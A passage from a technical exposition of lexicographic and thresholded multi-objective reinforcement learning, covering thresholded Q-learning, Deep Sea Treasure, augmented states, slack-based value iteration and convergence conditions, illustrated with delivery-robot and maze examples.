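Unclipped values err in the opposite direction. At the canteen door, the highest unclipped Q₁ is 0, for going round outside, so the table shows no risk in arriving at the door. But the robot will keep to the wall, which carries a risk of 0.8%. The right value for the next state depends on what the agent will do there. Neither version of the update fully accounts for this, so TLQ lacks the convergence guarantee of ordinary Q-learning.

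In 2011, Peter Vamplew and colleagues used a third version that also stores unclipped values but updates each table as if its objective were the only one, a shortcut Gábor and colleagues had warned against. This makes the value estimates too optimistic. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, writes that learning with a small table seems to work anyway, but he found that the optimism badly damaged learning in a neural network trained for many thresholds at once.

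Because their network's value estimates were inaccurate, Li and Czarnecki also replaced the filter's fixed threshold with a tolerance η, keeping every action whose value was within η of the best action's in that state. This makes the method a form of slack.

Li and Czarnecki point out that a hand-written rule can replace any of the learned tables, since each objective passes only a set of admissible actions to the next. When their agent explores, it picks one objective and chooses at random among the actions that the higher objectives allow, rather than among all its actions as in the usual scheme. The robot could try quick routes without trying the full-speed crossing, provided its safety estimates are already good.

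### Deep Sea Treasure

Thresholds can also select policies that no weighted sum can. The standard demonstration is Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world that Vamplew and colleagues introduced in their work between 2008 and 2011. A submarine starts in the top left corner and moves one cell at a time. Each step costs one unit of time, and the trip ends when the submarine reaches one of ten treasures. The deeper treasures are worth more but take longer to reach:

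| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |

All ten trips are Pareto-optimal, because any larger treasure takes longer to reach. The set of Pareto-optimal outcomes is called the Pareto front, and a weighted sum finds only the two ends of it. For example, the treasure worth 50 beats the nearest treasure only if a unit of treasure is worth more than 13/49 ≈ 0.27 steps, and it beats the farthest only if a unit is worth less than 5/74 ≈ 0.07 steps. No weight satisfies both conditions. Similar calculations exclude the other seven treasures in the middle. The best trip is to the nearest treasure when a unit of treasure is worth less than about 0.15 steps, and to the farthest when it is worth more.

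On a graph of treasure against time, the eight middle trips lie below the straight line between the two end trips, so this part of the front is concave. A weighted sum can't select any of the middle trips, because one of the end trips always scores higher.

Thresholding avoids this problem. Suppose treasure is the first objective, with τ₁ = 37, and time is the second. The treasures worth 50, 74 and 124 all clip to 37, and the submarine goes to the 50 because it is the quickest of the three to reach. Changing the threshold can select any of the ten trips.

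Vamplew and colleagues tested this with TLQ. According to Tercan and Prabhu, TLQ did much better than weighted sums when the whole front was concave or most solutions lay on concave parts. Weighted sums did better when the agent also received rewards before the end of the task. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, report that methods that combine the objectives into one number still often struggle to approximate the front accurately.

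How useful the concave points are depends on how the owner judges results. A submarine that goes to the farthest treasure on 72% of trips and to the nearest on the rest takes 14 steps on average, the same as going to the treasure worth 50, but it brings back 90 on average. An owner who cares about averages over many trips should prefer this mixture, and a weighted sum finds both of its parts. The treasure worth 50 is the better choice for an owner who needs at least 37 from every trip. In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two cases as utility from the average outcome and utility from a single run, and observe that most benchmarks of this kind suit the second.

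They also criticise Deep Sea Treasure for being too easy. The submarine can occupy only 60 cells, so a full Q-table has about 240 entries per objective. The environment is also deterministic, so the averaging flaw of the clipped update never shows up. Success on this task therefore shows what thresholds can express, but it is weak evidence that TLQ learns well in larger or noisier tasks.

### Many thresholds at once

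A threshold is often easier to state than a weight because it uses the objective's own units, as in Tercan and Prabhu's example, "I need to get there in 30 minutes". But setting a threshold requires some idea of what is achievable, as does setting the limit in a constrained MDP. A threshold that is too low sacrifices performance on the first objective, and one that is too high leaves the lower objectives with no influence. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) mentions two ways to find out what is achievable.

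One way to choose thresholds is to run a weighted-sum learner first and see what range of values it finds. In Deep Sea Treasure it would find the two ends of the range, 1 and 124, and the designer could place thresholds between them. Mapping the whole front then requires training a separate agent for each threshold. The number of agents rises steeply with the number of objectives: ten levels for each of three thresholded objectives make 1,000 combinations.

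Dornheim's generalised method, gTLO, trains one neural network for all thresholds by giving it the threshold as an input. The network first processes the state and then splits into one branch per objective. The branch for the first objective needs no threshold, because no higher objective restricts the actions. The branch for the second receives τ₁, which determines the admissible actions. Each training episode uses a randomly drawn threshold, so the user can choose a threshold after training without retraining the network.

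Dornheim tested gTLO on a version of Deep Sea Treasure in which the agent sees only an image of the screen. Each method had ten runs of 250,000 steps each. The table gives the share of the ten Pareto-optimal trips that each method found, and the hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of trade-offs the solutions cover. The best possible hypervolume is 1,155.

| Method | Share of trips found | Hypervolume |
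|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one network for all weights | 20% | 762 |
| Earlier deep TLQ, one network per threshold | 66% | 908 |
| gTLO, one network per threshold | 98% | 1,150 |
| gTLO, one network for all thresholds | 98% | 1,155 |

The weighted sum found only the two end points in every run, as the calculation above predicts. Sharing one network hardly changed gTLO's final result, but the shared network first found the whole front after about 61,000 steps on average, compared with about 142,000 for the separate networks. The separate networks were slower despite one advantage: Dornheim placed their ten thresholds midway between neighbouring treasures, which requires knowing the front, while the shared network drew its thresholds from 100 evenly spaced values.

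He then tried a harder task, a simulated press that shapes sheet metal into cups. The agent sets the force on the metal five times per cup and has to balance even wall thickness against low material use. Friction varies at random from cup to cup. After 2,500 cups, gTLO had found solutions across the whole range of trade-offs, while the weighted sum had found only solutions near the two ends even after 10,000. The separate networks were ahead early on, but the shared one overtook them after about 1,250 cups.

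Both tasks have a fixed end and give the thresholded reward only at that end. Dornheim states that gTLO, like other methods in this family, works only under these conditions. A task in which a robot accumulates small risks or costs along its route does not meet them.

The second way to get thresholds is to let the system set them. Conor Hayes and two co-authors presented this idea in 2020 as Dynamic Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering, for tasks with several agents and several objectives, where there are too many thresholds to set by hand. Their method derives each threshold from evaluations of the system's earlier performance. This saves the designer from guessing, but past performance only shows what the system has achieved so far. For an objective such as collision risk, the owner may need a stricter standard and would then have to set the threshold by hand.

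Dynamic thresholds and gTLO both make thresholds easier to choose, but they still filter actions by estimated Q-values in each state. More recent methods by Tercan and Prabhu and by Qiu and colleagues drop this filter and adjust the policy itself in directions that protect the higher-priority objectives.

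## Why thresholds break the Bellman equation

The Bellman equation lets an agent plan a trip one step at a time because the best way to continue from a state is the same for every trip that passes through it. A strict lexicographic order keeps this property, but a threshold breaks it. How much extra safety or speed matters then depends on how the whole trip compares with the threshold, including parts that are already over and parts that could have happened by chance but didn't.

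### A mixture that reverses the preference

Suppose the delivery robot's first objective is the probability that a parcel arrives, with threshold τ = 0.88, and its second is travel time. A fast route delivers 90% of parcels and a slow route delivers all of them. Clipping reduces both probabilities to 0.88, so the routes tie on the first objective and the robot takes the fast one.

Now suppose half of all parcels have to go by a lift that delivers only 70% of them, and the robot chooses a route for the other half. Overall, 80% of parcels arrive if it chooses the fast route and 85% if it chooses the slow one. Both figures are below the threshold, so clipping leaves them unchanged and the slow route ranks higher.

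This reversal violates Independence, which Shakerinava and colleagues compare to a cancellation law, since whatever two lotteries have in common should not affect the choice between them. Both plans include the lift, yet it determines which one is preferred. The constrained MDP with the 1% collision limit violated Independence in the same way, but there the shared trips brought both options within the limit, and here they push both outside it.

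Q-learning relies on the cancellation. The Bellman equation averages over the next states, but it picks the best action in each of them separately. Suppose a robot leaving the front door ends up by chance at either the lift or a junction where the two routes divide. The fast route is best for a robot starting at the junction, but the best plan from the front door is to take the slow route at the junction. Q-learning chooses the fast route at the junction first and never revisits that choice, so the robot delivers 80% of the parcels when 85% was possible. The robot takes the fast route whether the table stores clipped values, which predict 79%, or unclipped values, which predict 85%.

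### Reward that the state does not record

The same fault appears without chance events. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021), in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*, demonstrated it in Deep Sea Treasure, with time as the first objective and τ₁ = −16. The best trip within this limit reaches the treasure worth 50 in 14 steps.

After 13 steps, the submarine is one step above that treasure, and the treasure worth 124 is six steps away. The Q-table stores only the time still to come, so the two moves have time values of −1 and −6. Both are above the threshold of −16, so the moves tie on time and the agent goes for the larger treasure. It arrives after 19 steps, three over the limit.

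The mistake then spreads back to earlier states. After three steps in open water, the farthest treasure is 16 steps away and already seems to be within the limit, so on every longer trip the agent goes there and arrives too late. The table's values near the start include nearly all of the 19 steps, so the agent learns to stay out of open water. That leaves only the treasures worth 1 and 2, which it can reach within three steps. In twenty runs of 10,000 learning episodes each, the ordinary TLQ agent settled on treasures close to the start. An agent that also took account of the time already spent learned to fetch the treasure worth 50.

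Let P be the reward collected so far, and let x and y be the future rewards of two actions. Without discounting, the agent should compare

min(τ, P + x) with min(τ, P + y)

Without the clip, P would cancel from both sides. With the clip, futures of −1 and −6 both clip to −16 at P = 0, but at P = −13 the totals are −14 and −19, and only the first meets the threshold. The submarine's state includes its position but not P, so the right choice in a state depends on how the submarine got there. This violates the Memorylessness axiom of Shakerinava and colleagues, because 13 ordinary steps have reversed a preference between two futures.

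Small allowances can also add up. Suppose the robot goes through ten corridors, each with a safe side and a shortcut that carries a 0.9% risk of a collision, and τ₁ = −0.01. If the Q-values assume the safest behaviour after the current corridor, every shortcut has a Q₁ of −0.009 and passes the filter. The robot takes all ten, with a total risk of 8.6%, and with more corridors the risk approaches 100%. Li and Czarnecki warn that even if some policy meets the threshold from every state, the policies that pass the filter can be arbitrarily bad. They consider the method suitable only for tasks that tolerate small local imperfections.

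### Which tasks are affected

Tercan and Prabhu sort tasks by the kind of objective. An endpoint objective gives reward only in final states, like the treasure. A path objective gives reward in at least one other state, like travel time. An objective is terminating if an episode that ends has a higher return than one that never ends, which pushes the agent towards a final state. Travel time is terminating, but a penalty for a collision that ends the trip is not, because an agent can avoid the penalty by never finishing. The results for TLQ then fall into four groups.

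| Thresholded objective and last objective | TLQ |
|---|---|
| Endpoint objective first (treasure), terminating objective last (time) | Worked in Deep Sea Treasure |
| Non-terminating endpoint objective first (collisions) | Worked in Li and Czarnecki's simulated driving |
| Path objective first (time) | Failed in experiments by Vamplew and others in 2011 |
| Terminating endpoint objective first (reaching a goal), non-terminating objective last (avoiding bad ground) | Failed in Tercan and Prabhu's maze |

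Endpoint objectives are easier because P stays at zero until the last step, so the state omits nothing about past reward. However, the two successes are single case studies, and Tercan (2022), in the master's thesis *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning*, expects TLQ to fail on many other tasks of the same two kinds. It fails in the ten corridors, for example, where a collision is an endpoint objective. Tercan and Prabhu later found that TLQ also fails to find the right fruit in Fruit Tree Navigation, where an agent turns left or right five times to reach a fruit with six nutrients and receives a reward only at the fruit.

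### The maze

The failure in the last row of the table occurs in a nine-cell grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | free | goal | free |
| **Centre** | bad | bad | free |
| **Bottom** | free | start | free |

The first objective is to reach the goal, which gives a reward of, say, 1. The second is to avoid bad cells, each of which carries a penalty of 5. The direct path takes two steps and crosses a bad cell. The detour along the right-hand column takes four steps and crosses none. A designer who ranks the objectives in this order wants the detour, because the agent reaches the goal on either path.

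With γ = 0.9, moving up from the start has a Q₁ of 0.9, because the reward comes one step later, and moving right has a Q₁ of 0.729. If τ₁ = 1, only the final step into the goal reaches the threshold. Everywhere else the agent takes the action with the higher Q₁, so it walks over the bad cell and the second objective has no effect.

Without discounting, every action that keeps the goal within reach has a Q₁ of 1, so these actions all tie. The agent then only has to avoid bad cells, which it can do by staying in the bottom row forever. This half of the problem also occurs without thresholds. A robot with a strict priority order stays in its loading bay for the same reason when its first priority is to deliver eventually.

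The designer could instead keep the discount, store unclipped values and lower the threshold to 0.729. This lets the agent set out on the detour, but it may still never reach the goal. In the top right corner, moving left enters the goal and has a Q₁ of 1, while moving right into the wall wastes a step and has a Q₁ of 0.9. Both actions pass the threshold and neither touches a bad cell, so the agent has no reason to prefer the goal. Tercan describes a circular region around the goal in which every state is good enough. A threshold above 0.9 would rule out bumping into the wall, but then neither action at the start would pass, and the agent would cross the bad cell again. This problem doesn't show up in Deep Sea Treasure when treasure comes first, because the second objective, time, gives the submarine a reason to finish.

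A tolerance η around the best action does no better. To allow the detour at the start, η must be at least 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171. To rule out bumping into the wall in the corner, it must be below 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Both conditions can hold only if γ is below about 0.62, but designers usually set γ close to 1. Replacing the goal reward with a reward of −1 per step also fails. The detour adds two steps and a bump adds one, so any tolerance that permits the detour also lets the agent bump into the wall forever.

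Thresholds can fail even if the second objective does push the agent to finish, as a longer maze shows. It is three cells wide and eleven high, with four barriers between start and goal. Crossing the first or last barrier incurs a penalty of 5, and crossing either middle barrier incurs a penalty of 4. The direct route takes 10 steps, with a total penalty of 18. The right-hand column takes 12 steps and crosses only the middle barriers, with a total penalty of 8. No single threshold selects it, because Q₁ rises towards the goal, so a threshold low enough to permit a detour round the first barrier permits every later detour too. A tolerance also fails, because the loss from a detour is largest near the goal, so a tolerance that permits a detour round the last barrier permits all the earlier ones. In both cases, the agent also goes round the middle barriers.

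Tercan and Prabhu tried to repair the method within Q-learning. In their most promising attempt, the update for the first objective uses the action that the second objective will select, instead of the action with the best Q₁. This corrects the optimism, but the values may never converge. For example, in the top right corner with the threshold of 0.729, bumping into the wall has a Q₁ of 0.9 while the agent's policy is to move left, so bumping meets the threshold. If the agent then starts to bump, each update multiplies that estimate by 0.9 until it falls below the threshold. The agent moves left again, the estimate returns to 0.9, and the cycle repeats. A buffer around the threshold can stop the policy from oscillating, but the policy then depends on the initial estimates.

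### Adding the past to the state

The standard repair is to give the agent the missing information. The state becomes a pair (s, P), which Peter Geibel called an augmented state in 2006, and the filter compares the total for the whole trip with the threshold. With discounting, the agent also has to count its steps. At step t, an action passes if

P + γᵗ · Q₁ ≥ τ₁, or equivalently Q₁ ≥ (τ₁ − P) / γᵗ

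In the small maze P is zero until the goal, so with τ₁ = 0.729 the required Q₁ rises from 0.729 at the start to 0.81, 0.9 and finally 1. The detour meets each of these exactly. Bumping into the wall in the corner now fails, because its Q₁ is 0.9 and the agent needs 1. In the long maze, τ₁ = 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.314 allows the agent 12 steps, and the right-hand column is the route of that length with the lowest penalty. A step counter produces these rising thresholds automatically. Tercan had considered thresholds that rise towards the goal, but rejected them because the designer would have to set them by hand.

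Augmenting the state can sometimes turn the task into an ordinary MDP. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a driver wants to reach the most enjoyable destination and has a budget for motorway tolls. An employer refunds anything within the budget, so the driver gains nothing by spending less. The state is the current city together with the money left. The driver receives a reward only on arrival, which is the pleasure of the destination if the trip stayed within budget and a penalty proportional to the overspending if it did not. They prove that this reward ranks any two trips as the thresholded order does, so ordinary Q-learning applies and keeps its convergence guarantee.

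However, the proof compares only completed trips and doesn't cover gambles between them. If the tolls are uncertain, an agent that maximizes expected reward will accept a small chance of overspending for a much nicer city, as it would with any weighted sum. Tercan and Prabhu also point out that until the agent has learned to keep to the budget, every arrival brings a penalty and driving around brings no reward or penalty, so it may learn never to arrive.

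The main drawback is the number of states. With 20 possible values for the time spent, the Q-table for Deep Sea Treasure would grow from 240 entries per objective to 4,800. Vamplew and colleagues note that this task can avoid the increase because it is deterministic. A fixed policy always reaches a given cell with the same P, so the agent needs P to choose an action but not to index the table. This no longer holds when rewards are random. If each of 20 steps can subtract either of two amounts, and the amounts differ from step to step, there can be over a million different totals. A neural network can take P as one extra input, but it still has to learn how the best action changes with P, and each additional threshold adds another total to track.

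### Rewards after deployment

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent doesn't need rewards after training, because its policy depends only on the state, but an agent with an augmented state still needs them to update P. Vamplew and Foale pointed this out in April 2026 in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. Earlier work had mostly measured how such agents perform during learning.

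In one example, the first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and always leads to the same state. The agent then chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4) for the second step. The episode's score is the lower of the two objectives' totals. An agent that knows the first reward picks the other one and scores 4 every time. An agent that sees only the state picks wrong half the time and scores 2 on average, even if it chooses at random. The same need to know past rewards arises with any non-linear way of combining objectives, including thresholds.

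Rewards remain available after training in a video game or in online trading, but they may not for a physical robot. Vamplew and Foale cite robots that learned to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids while thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers measured the reward. An ordinary agent can work outside the laboratory without this equipment, but an agent with an augmented state still needs it. If a reward sensor breaks, that agent can no longer follow its policy, even though its other sensors still work.

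Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict rewards from the transitions seen in training. This is easier than most reward modelling, because the true rewards are available as examples. But a model can only predict the average of an unpredictable reward. In the example it would predict (2, 2) for the first step, a total the agent has never received and cannot use to decide which reward to pick next. Vamplew and Foale then add a safe alternative at the start, which always ends with (3, 3) and scores 3. An agent with the true rewards can score 4 and should ignore this option, but an agent without them would otherwise score 2 and should take it. If the true rewards will be missing after deployment, the designer should therefore train the agent on the model's predictions from the outset.

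This matters more when the thresholded objective is hard to measure outside a laboratory, such as the force on a fragile object. The robot can track travel time with a clock and tolls by adding up what it has paid.

### Is the algorithm or the objective at fault?

In the mazes and in Deep Sea Treasure, the failure comes from the algorithm. The thresholded order selects a sensible route from the start, but TLQ misses that route because it applies the full threshold again in every state. Tercan and Prabhu's policy-gradient method, which evaluates a policy only from the start, can solve the small maze without an augmented state.

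The failure in the lift example is harder to blame on the algorithm, because there is no optimal policy for it to find. Tercan and Prabhu define an optimal policy as one that is at least as good as any other from every state. Such a policy always exists under a strict order with discounting, but none exists here with τ = 0.88, because the fast route is best from the junction and the slow route is best from the front door. Adding P to the state does not help, because the robot has collected no reward when it reaches the junction, wherever it started.

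The designer can restore Independence by clipping each trip's result at the threshold and then averaging. Mixing two plans then mixes their scores in the same proportion, so a part common to two mixtures cancels when they are compared. If the state includes P and a step count, the task is again a lexicographic MDP, with the clipped total as its first objective. But this requirement is different from a threshold on the average, and often stricter. With a ten-minute threshold on each trip, a policy that is a minute late once in a thousand trips ranks below one that is never late, however much better it does on the second objective.

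A threshold applied to each trip has no effect when the objective has only two outcomes. A parcel counts as 1 if it arrives and 0 if it does not. Capping the 1 at 0.88 leaves arrival better than failure, so the slow route, which always delivers, still beats the fast route, which delivers 90% of the time. Likewise, a 1% limit on collisions has no effect when applied to each trip, because a trip either has a collision or does not.

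Such a limit only makes sense as an average over many trips, and a designer who wants one has to accept the reversal. At the junction, the robot takes the slow route to make up for parcels that went missing in a lift it is not using. This may be reasonable for a company that has promised an 88% delivery rate across its whole service, but it means that the robot's best action depends on what happens to other parcels, which the robot cannot learn from any record of its own trip. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments to examine the further difficulties that randomness causes for methods based on Q-values.

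## Slack: allowing a bounded loss on the higher objective

Slack sets a limit relative to the best achievable result, such as "at most 20% slower than the fastest route", whereas a threshold sets a fixed level in advance, such as "arrive within 30 minutes". If the fastest route takes 20 minutes, this slack allows 24 minutes and the threshold allows 30. If roadworks raise the fastest time to 40 minutes, the slack allows 48 and no route meets the threshold.

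With a slack of δ₁ on the first objective, the designer keeps every policy whose J₁ is within δ₁ of the best achievable value. The designer then finds the best J₂ among these policies, keeps those within δ₂ of it, and continues down the list. Setting every δ to zero gives the strict lexicographic order.

Slack lets the delivery robot leave its loading bay. A parked robot has a collision risk of zero, so δ₁ = 0.005 allows any policy with a risk of up to 0.5%. The slow corridor is just within this limit, and it beats parking on travel time. In a building where every route has a risk above 0.5%, the robot stays parked.

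Like the strict order, slack always leaves the agent at least one policy, because the best policy for the first objective qualifies. However, slack does not guarantee that the agent will reach a required level on that objective. For example, a delivery can satisfy a slack rule that allows 48 minutes and still miss a customer's 30-minute deadline.

Safety can be a lower-priority objective. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein consider agents whose model of the world omits some harmful side effects. They learn a penalty for these effects from feedback and use slack on the agent's main task to reduce them. This approach worked in the three domains they tested.

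### Lexicographic value iteration

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, built slack into a planning method. Planning differs from learning in that the program already knows the transition probabilities and rewards. The standard planning method, value iteration, starts with a guess for the value of each state and recomputes all the values from the Bellman equation until they stop changing. The lexicographic version works through the objectives in order:

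1. Run value iteration for the first objective, using all actions.
2. In each state, keep the actions whose Q₁ is within a tolerance η₁ of the best.
3. Run value iteration for the second objective, using only the remaining actions, and continue in the same way.

The designer sets a slack δ for the whole policy, but the filter needs a tolerance η for each state. The two numbers differ because the losses add up. Each Q₁ assumes that after the next action the agent will do whatever is best for the first objective. In fact it may give up another η in the next state, and again in the one after. A loss t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as a loss now, so the total is at most

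η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ)

The same bound follows from one step of reasoning. Let L be the largest loss that the filtered policy can suffer from any state. The agent's current action costs it at most η, and everything after that costs at most L, discounted by γ. So L ≤ η + γL, which gives L ≤ η/(1 − γ). To keep the total within δ, Wray and colleagues set

η = (1 − γ) · δ

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 1, the tolerance is only 0.01.

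An agent can reach this worst-case bound. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, which have rewards of η and 0. An agent that always takes the second action loses only η at each step, but η/(1 − γ) overall.

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the formula gives a tolerance of zero. If a trip lasts at most N steps, the same reasoning bounds the loss by Nη, so the designer can use η = δ/N. If trips can last forever, a tolerance can let the agent waste time forever, as it did by bumping into the wall in the small maze. A tolerance proportional to the remaining time has the same problem. If it allows trips up to 20% longer than the fastest, a robot 20 minutes from its destination can wait a minute, then wait again, and never arrive.

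### Orders that change with the state

Wray and colleagues also let the priority order depend on the state. Their example is a car that can steer itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. An attentive driver puts arriving quickly ahead of saving effort, and a tired driver does the reverse. The state records the direction of travel, whether the driver is tired, and whether the car is steering itself. At each intersection, the policy chooses a road and whether to switch on self-driving. An attentive driver becomes tired with probability 0.1.

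Wray and colleagues allowed 10 seconds of slack on travel time and computed policies on real street maps from ten US cities. On a map of central Boston, the attentive driver gets a direct route and the tired driver gets a longer one where the car can drive itself. Under the strict formula, if γ were 0.99, the 10 seconds would allow a tolerance of only 0.1 seconds per intersection, so an attentive driver would take a self-driving road only if it was almost exactly as quick. The researchers note that designers can relax the bound in practice.

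To handle several orders, the algorithm divides the states into groups with one order each. It solves one group at a time while holding the values in the other groups fixed, and repeats this until nothing changes. Each group always converges on its own, but the whole process might not, because changing the actions in one group also changes the values that other groups used for filtering. The convergence proof therefore assumes that the group with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed. The driving model seems to suit this assumption, since drivers only go from attentive to tired, so the values for tired drivers don't depend on those for attentive ones.

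Wray and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each group of states is a player. No group can gain more than the slack by changing only its own actions. This is weaker than being the best policy overall, since the players in an equilibrium could sometimes all do better by changing their actions together.

A weighted sum of the objectives can't always reproduce a lexicographic policy with slack. In a four-state example, it gives the intended policy in one pair of states only if the first objective has a weight of exactly 1/3, and in the other pair only if that weight is exactly 2/3, so no single weight works for both. The lexicographic method usually takes only modestly more computation. On a map of New York with 3,608 states, it took about 16,200 seconds, compared with about 14,500 for a weighted sum, though on a map of Austin it took more than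 four times as long as the weighted sum. Running the lexicographic method on a graphics processor cut the New York time to 526 seconds.

Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, extend the idea to agents that pass through several contexts, each with its own order of objectives and possibly its own rewards. They compute one policy for each order, then merge the policies so that they don't conflict.

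### What a per-state tolerance loses

The formula η = (1 − γ)δ protects the first objective but can sacrifice large gains on the second. Suppose a robot has only one real choice, a detour that loses 0.5 on the first objective and gains 1,000 on the second. A slack of δ = 1 allows the detour, but with γ = 0.99 the tolerance η is 0.01, so the filter removes it. The filter would remove it however large the gain was, so there is no limit to how much the robot can lose on the second objective. This happens because the formula divides the slack evenly over all future steps, so the robot can't use it all on one decision.

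Ignoring the formula and setting η = δ = 1 would keep the detour, but the total loss could then exceed δ. In the single-state example of Skalse and colleagues, the agent could lose 1 at every step, and 100 in total, in exchange for tiny gains on the second objective. This loss grows as γ approaches 1.

Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein showed in 2015 that the policies found by such local filtering can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the slack. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein report this result in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* and attribute it to a filter that restricts the actions too much. The problem comes from the slack rather than the ranking itself. Li and Sun (2017) proved in *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* that, for a strict order and a fixed number of steps, filtering with exact ties finds an optimal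 policy by working backwards from the last step.

Pineda and colleagues also found an exact method for slack, which treats the task as a series of constrained MDPs:

1. Find the best achievable J₁, written J₁*.
2. Maximise J₂ subject to J₁ ≥ J₁* − δ₁, and call the result J₂*.
3. Maximise J₃ subject to J₁ ≥ J₁* − δ₁ and J₂ ≥ J₂* − δ₂, and continue in the same way.

Each limit is set from the previous stage's solution, which satisfies it, so every stage has a solution. A linear program can solve each stage. Its variables are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The agent must leave each state as often as it enters it, except at the start and the goal, and both the objectives and the limits are sums of these counts weighted by fixed rewards. The program optimizes the whole policy at once, so it can use the slack wherever it most improves the current objective.

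As in other constrained MDPs, the best policy may have to choose actions at random. Lexicographic value iteration looks only for deterministic policies, so it can't find one that does. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, while the linear program, which allows random choices, can be solved in polynomial time.

With three or more objectives, extra slack on a higher objective can worsen the result on the lowest-priority one. Suppose policy A has costs of 0, 10 and 1, policy B has costs of 1, 5 and 9, and δ₂ = 1. With δ₁ = 0, only A qualifies, and the third cost is 1. With δ₁ = 1, B also qualifies and lowers the best second cost to 5. A's second cost of 10 now exceeds the limit of 6, so the agent takes B and the third cost rises to 9.

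Miura and colleagues compared the exact method with lexicographic value iteration on three kinds of task. In a simulated search for a survivor, raising the tolerance made value iteration's results jump, while the exact method's trade-offs changed smoothly. On a simulated racetrack, the two methods often scored similarly, though value iteration's scores fluctuated more. On one track, value iteration never gave up any time for the lower objectives, but this made little difference to the result. The arbitrarily large loss is therefore a worst case, and the actual loss on these tasks was much smaller.

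An exact solution takes more computation because the full linear program covers every state. Miura and colleagues reduce this with a heuristic search, which uses optimistic estimates of the remaining cost to skip states that a good policy wouldn't visit. On an open racetrack with 74,636 states, one version examined 1,952 of them and finished in 26 seconds, compared with 362 seconds for the full program. On a narrow track where most states mattered, the search usually saved little or no time.

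### Learning with a tolerance

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues gave a learning algorithm that, unlike planning, needs no model of the environment. It keeps one Q-table per objective and applies the same filter to the learned values. The agent usually picks at random among the actions left after filtering on every objective, and sometimes explores by taking any action. The algorithm updates the Q-values as thresholded Q-learning does, but without clipping, so the maximum still covers only the admissible actions in the next state. Each objective can have its own discount factor.

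Convergence can be proved because there are no thresholds. No higher objective restricts the first table, so it follows ordinary Q-learning and converges to the true values. Once its estimates are accurate enough, the filter for the first objective stops changing. The second table is then learning in an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, so it converges too, and the same argument applies to each later table.

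Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under conditions close to those for ordinary Q-learning, plus one on the tolerance. For every objective, the tolerance must be above zero and below the smallest gap between the Q-values of any two actions in the same state. Exploration must fade over time without stopping too early. The proof also covers two variants that update towards the value of the agent's actual behaviour in the next state instead of the maximum Q-value. A separate proof covers double Q-learning, which keeps two tables per objective to reduce overestimation.

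### The condition on ties

Taken literally, the condition on the tolerance defeats the purpose of the algorithm. If two actions have exactly the same Q₁, the smallest gap is zero, so no tolerance can lie strictly between zero and that gap. If no two actions tie, a tolerance below the smallest gap leaves only one action after the first filter, so the lower objectives never affect which action is chosen.

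A weaker condition is enough for the proof, which uses the stated condition only to show that the filter eventually keeps exactly the actions with the highest true value. Several actions can share that value. The paper's supplement also discusses two actions with equal true Q-values, so the authors clearly meant to allow ties. The condition is therefore best read as requiring the tolerance to be smaller than the smallest nonzero gap.

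Suppose the filter keeps every action whose estimated value is within η of the highest estimate. Let g be the smallest nonzero gap between the true values of the best action and any other action still admissible, and suppose every estimate is within ε of its true value. Two actions that tie for best have estimates at most 2ε apart, so the filter keeps both if 2ε ≤ η. The estimate for any worse action is at least g − 2ε below the highest estimate, so the filter removes it if g − 2ε > η. For any η between 0 and g, both conditions hold once the errors are small enough, and the filter then keeps exactly the best actions.

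At the canteen door, the four actions had Q₁ values of 0, −0.004, −0.008 and −0.030. The theorem therefore requires a tolerance below 0.004, and the robot then goes round outside, as it does under the strict order. With η = 0.005, waiting for a gap also passes the filter, and the robot waits because that is quicker. A tolerance that satisfies the theorem therefore only lets the filter recognise actions whose true values are tied, since their estimates are never exactly equal, and provides no slack.

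Skalse and colleagues call this condition quite strong, because the designer usually can't know the gap in advance. Shrinking the tolerance towards zero during learning could remove the need to know it. But if the tolerance shrinks faster than the errors in the estimates, the filter may keep discarding one of two tied actions. Skalse and colleagues expect a slow enough decrease to work, but they have not proved it. They also allow a tolerance proportional to the best Q-value, which helps if the designer doesn't know the scale of the rewards.

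### Larger tolerances

If a tolerance is too large for the theorem but the other conditions hold, Skalse and colleagues still guarantee that, in the limit, the policy's J₁ and J₂ are each at most η/(1 − γ) below those of a lexicographically optimal policy. The bound on J₁ is the same as in planning, so a designer who wants a slack of δ on the first objective can again set η = (1 − γ)δ. The bound on J₂ is relative only to the strict optimum, so it does not guarantee the larger gains on J₂ that the slack would allow.

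There is no such guarantee for the third objective or any below it. Suppose η = 0.01 and an agent has two actions in some state:

| Action | Q₁ | Q₂ | Q₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| B | −0.005 | 5.02 | −1,000 |

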